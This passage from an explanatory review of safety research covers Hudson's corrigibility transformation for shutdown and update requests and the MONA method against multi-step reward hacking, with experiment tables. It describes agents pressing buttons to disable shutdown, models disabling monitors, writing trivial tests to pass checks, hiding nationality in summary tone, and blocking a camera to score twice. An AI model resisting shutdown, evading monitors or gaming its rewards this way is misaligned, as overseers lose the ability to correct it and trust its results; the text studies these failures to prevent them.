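Hudson adds in a footnote that the method doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates when doing so loses no reward. If the button were on the direct route and took no extra time to press, pressing it and leaving it alone would both earn 34.1. Hudson therefore advises designers to make any interference with the update channel reduce the agent's reward at least slightly. If pressing the button saved a move, the agent would receive 32 × 0.95³ + 8 = 35.4 and would press it, as Carey's agent did when avoiding the button state was slightly better than entering it. The agent also won't give up any value to keep the channel working, because its predictions treat every request as refused.

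An agent could also build other agents that resist updates. Hudson extends the method by letting the agent refuse updates on behalf of everything it builds, then scoring its actions as if it had refused. A penalty larger than any possible difference in Q makes it avoid building agents that would reject updates or fail to pass on the property of accepting them. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such agents, but nobody has a general definition of what belongs on it. The objections to AUP showed that even something as simple as a rolling boulder might count as a subagent.

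### Depending on the predictions

Unlike errors in a potential, which cancel over a trajectory, errors in these predictions directly affect the agent's choices. If the program overestimates the detour by 5, the detour earns 34.2 and the direct route 34.1, so the agent presses the button. An error can't make refusing better than accepting on the same route, because both use the same prediction and only accepting earns the bonus. But this helps little if the agent has chosen a route where no request can reach it.

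Exact values are available only in small problems. For larger problems, Hudson suggests predicting the values with a critic, a second output added to the agent's neural network. The critic has to learn what happens after a refusal, so the agent must sometimes refuse real requests during training. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing have the same result, so the critic can learn about both from either choice. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* conjectures that the rate of refusals could fall towards zero. A commenter objected that training an agent that can still refuse seems feasible only in a simulation. The reply was that a pretrained model would need less of this training, and that training outside a simulation is difficult for any method.

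Rewarding the critic only for accuracy may also give it an incentive to mislead. It can assign a high value to an action whose results are easy to predict, so that the agent chooses that action and the prediction comes true. Hudson proposes training two critics in zero-sum competition, so that neither benefits from influencing the agent's choice.

The method also assumes that the agent follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. An agent that instead chose a whole policy at once could prefer one that leads it into high-reward states, even if it cared only about its reward at a single moment. According to *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, ordinary training probably favours causal reasoning, but there is no reliable way to ensure it.

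Even with perfect predictions, the agent pursues the original goal, including any mistakes in that goal, until someone stops it. The post gives the extreme example of an agent trying to take over the world to make paperclips. A transformed version of this agent would stop if told to, but it would do whatever damage it could before then.

### Tests in grids and with language models

Hudson's first experiment used a grid with two shutdown tiles on the way to the goal, one representing a designated channel and the other an undesignated one. The agent could refuse requests only from the designated channel. Each tile had its own button and triggered 90 per cent of the time. The agent was meant to disable the undesignated tile, leave the designated one working and accept its requests.

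Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods. The table gives the results when both tiles were active at the start.

| Training method | Reached the goal | Disabled the designated tile | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 87.5% | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Reward of 2 for accepting shutdown | 85.9% | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting shutdown | 85.9% | 10.9% | 75.0% | 9.4% |
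| No ability to refuse | 48.4% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 89.1% |

The transformed agents could receive at most about 90 per cent of requests, and they accepted nearly all of those. When the designated tile was off, all of them reached the goal. If an agent couldn't refuse, it often pressed the button instead, as the theory predicts.

The comparison with the large shutdown reward is less informative, because the agents given that reward hadn't learned the best policy for it. Shutdown was worth 128 and the goal only 32, so the best policy was to accept at once, and to step back onto the tile if no request came. These agents refused in three quarters of runs. All the agents began training on routes where they refused shutdown. The transformed agents then received a bonus every time they chose to accept, which is much easier to learn from than an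 occasional large reward.

In the second experiment, agents earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit they picked. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to switch to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted an update in 95 to 98 per cent of test runs, depending on how much fruit there was, while agents with the original reward accepted in about 5 per cent. A reward of 64 for accepting worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful (96 per cent) but less well when it was scarce (74 per cent). Agents that couldn't refuse avoided supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces per run, compared with 7.82 for agents with the original reward.

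When Hudson described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt, they disabled a monitor 1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent under the original goal. Training a language model on the transformed reward remains future work.

### Taking the long-term value from an overseer

*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also uses a myopic agent, but an overseer supplies the estimate of long-term value. The reward for an action is the immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, but it has to score the action without seeing its results.

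The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designer would not want. In the paper's Camera Dropbox grid, the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The agent gains 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step.

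Suppose the intended plan takes 10 steps and blocking the camera takes 30 steps in total. The returns are then 0.9 and 1.7. Hudson's transformation preserves the actions that are best under the original reward, so a transformed agent would block the camera, although it would stop if asked. In MONA, the agent blocks the camera only if the overseer approves of the first step towards it. The overseer can prevent this without recognizing the plan, as long as that step doesn't look better than the ordinary ones.

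Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with perfect approval scores is optimal for the original task, and that an agent whose scores are based on an expert's values does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an expert always leaves parcels at the front desk, but would deliver a parcel if already in the office. Being in the office is then worth 10 under the expert's policy, so walking there scores 9. Leaving the parcel at the desk scores 6, so the agent walks to the office and does better than the expert.

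If the overseer wrongly believes that the office is worth only 5, walking scores 4.5 and the agent uses the desk. The method reduces performance in such cases because the agent won't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In their January 2025 paper, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

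### What MONA prevented

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, thorough tests.

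In the second task, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Each decision scored 1 if it matched the rewarded one and −1 if it didn't, so a model that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded this by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its performance.

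In Camera Dropbox, agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while MONA agents did not. Even an agent that had already learned to block the camera stopped doing so under MONA, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering that strategy. When approval scores were poor, agents needed to plan a few steps ahead to complete the task, but some planning horizons still gave good performance without reward hacking.

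Myopia does nothing to prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, a model can pass its tests by storing the expected answers in its code, so the researchers penalized long code. They also don't claim that MONA rules out every multi-step hack, because an action that earns high approval may happen to set one up.

### How much depends on the approval

In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) questioned how much of the success in the programming task came from myopia. If the first reward depended only on correctness, ten trivial tests would score as highly as ten good ones, so training would not favour the good ones. Lindner, who worked on MONA, agreed and said the model scoring the tests probably favoured thorough ones even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a reward for correctness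 alone. Lindner considered the imperfect scorer realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd. Ordinary training used the same scorer and still produced trivial tests, so myopia made a difference, but it needed an overseer that at least slightly preferred the better action.

Filan also raised Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who scores an action by imagining where it leads can be mistaken. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and the overseer approves each paragraph because the finished book seems likely to sell well, without realizing that it will be propaganda for AI. The overseer then rewards a harmful long-term plan one paragraph at a time, even though the agent is myopic.

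Basing the scores on real outcomes would make them more accurate but can bring back the original problem. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by giving each summary to a separate, fixed model and using the reward for that model's decision as the approval score. The model in training learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed model, and nationality again affected the decisions. In the extreme case, where an overseer watches the whole episode and scores each action by the total reward that follows, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

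Hudson's method is close to that extreme because its critic learns from the rewards that actually follow each action. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* considers using a person's estimates instead, as in MONA, but expects a meaningful loss of capability. The choice depends on whether the designer worries more about lost capability or about the agent exploiting the reward. With its own predictions, the agent can find strategies that no person would think of, including ways to exploit the reward, and people have to stop it in time. Using an overseer's predictions rules out many of those strategies, including good ones.

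A practical version of MONA would probably need a learned model to give approval, since people can't score every action. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this with two classifiers, one estimating the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and used the difference as the approval score.

| Agent in Camera Dropbox | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
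|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team released. For the third, Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. The agent usually failed at the task, so the absence of hacking may mean only that it had not learned enough to hack. Longer training could teach it either the intended behaviour or how to exploit the classifiers.
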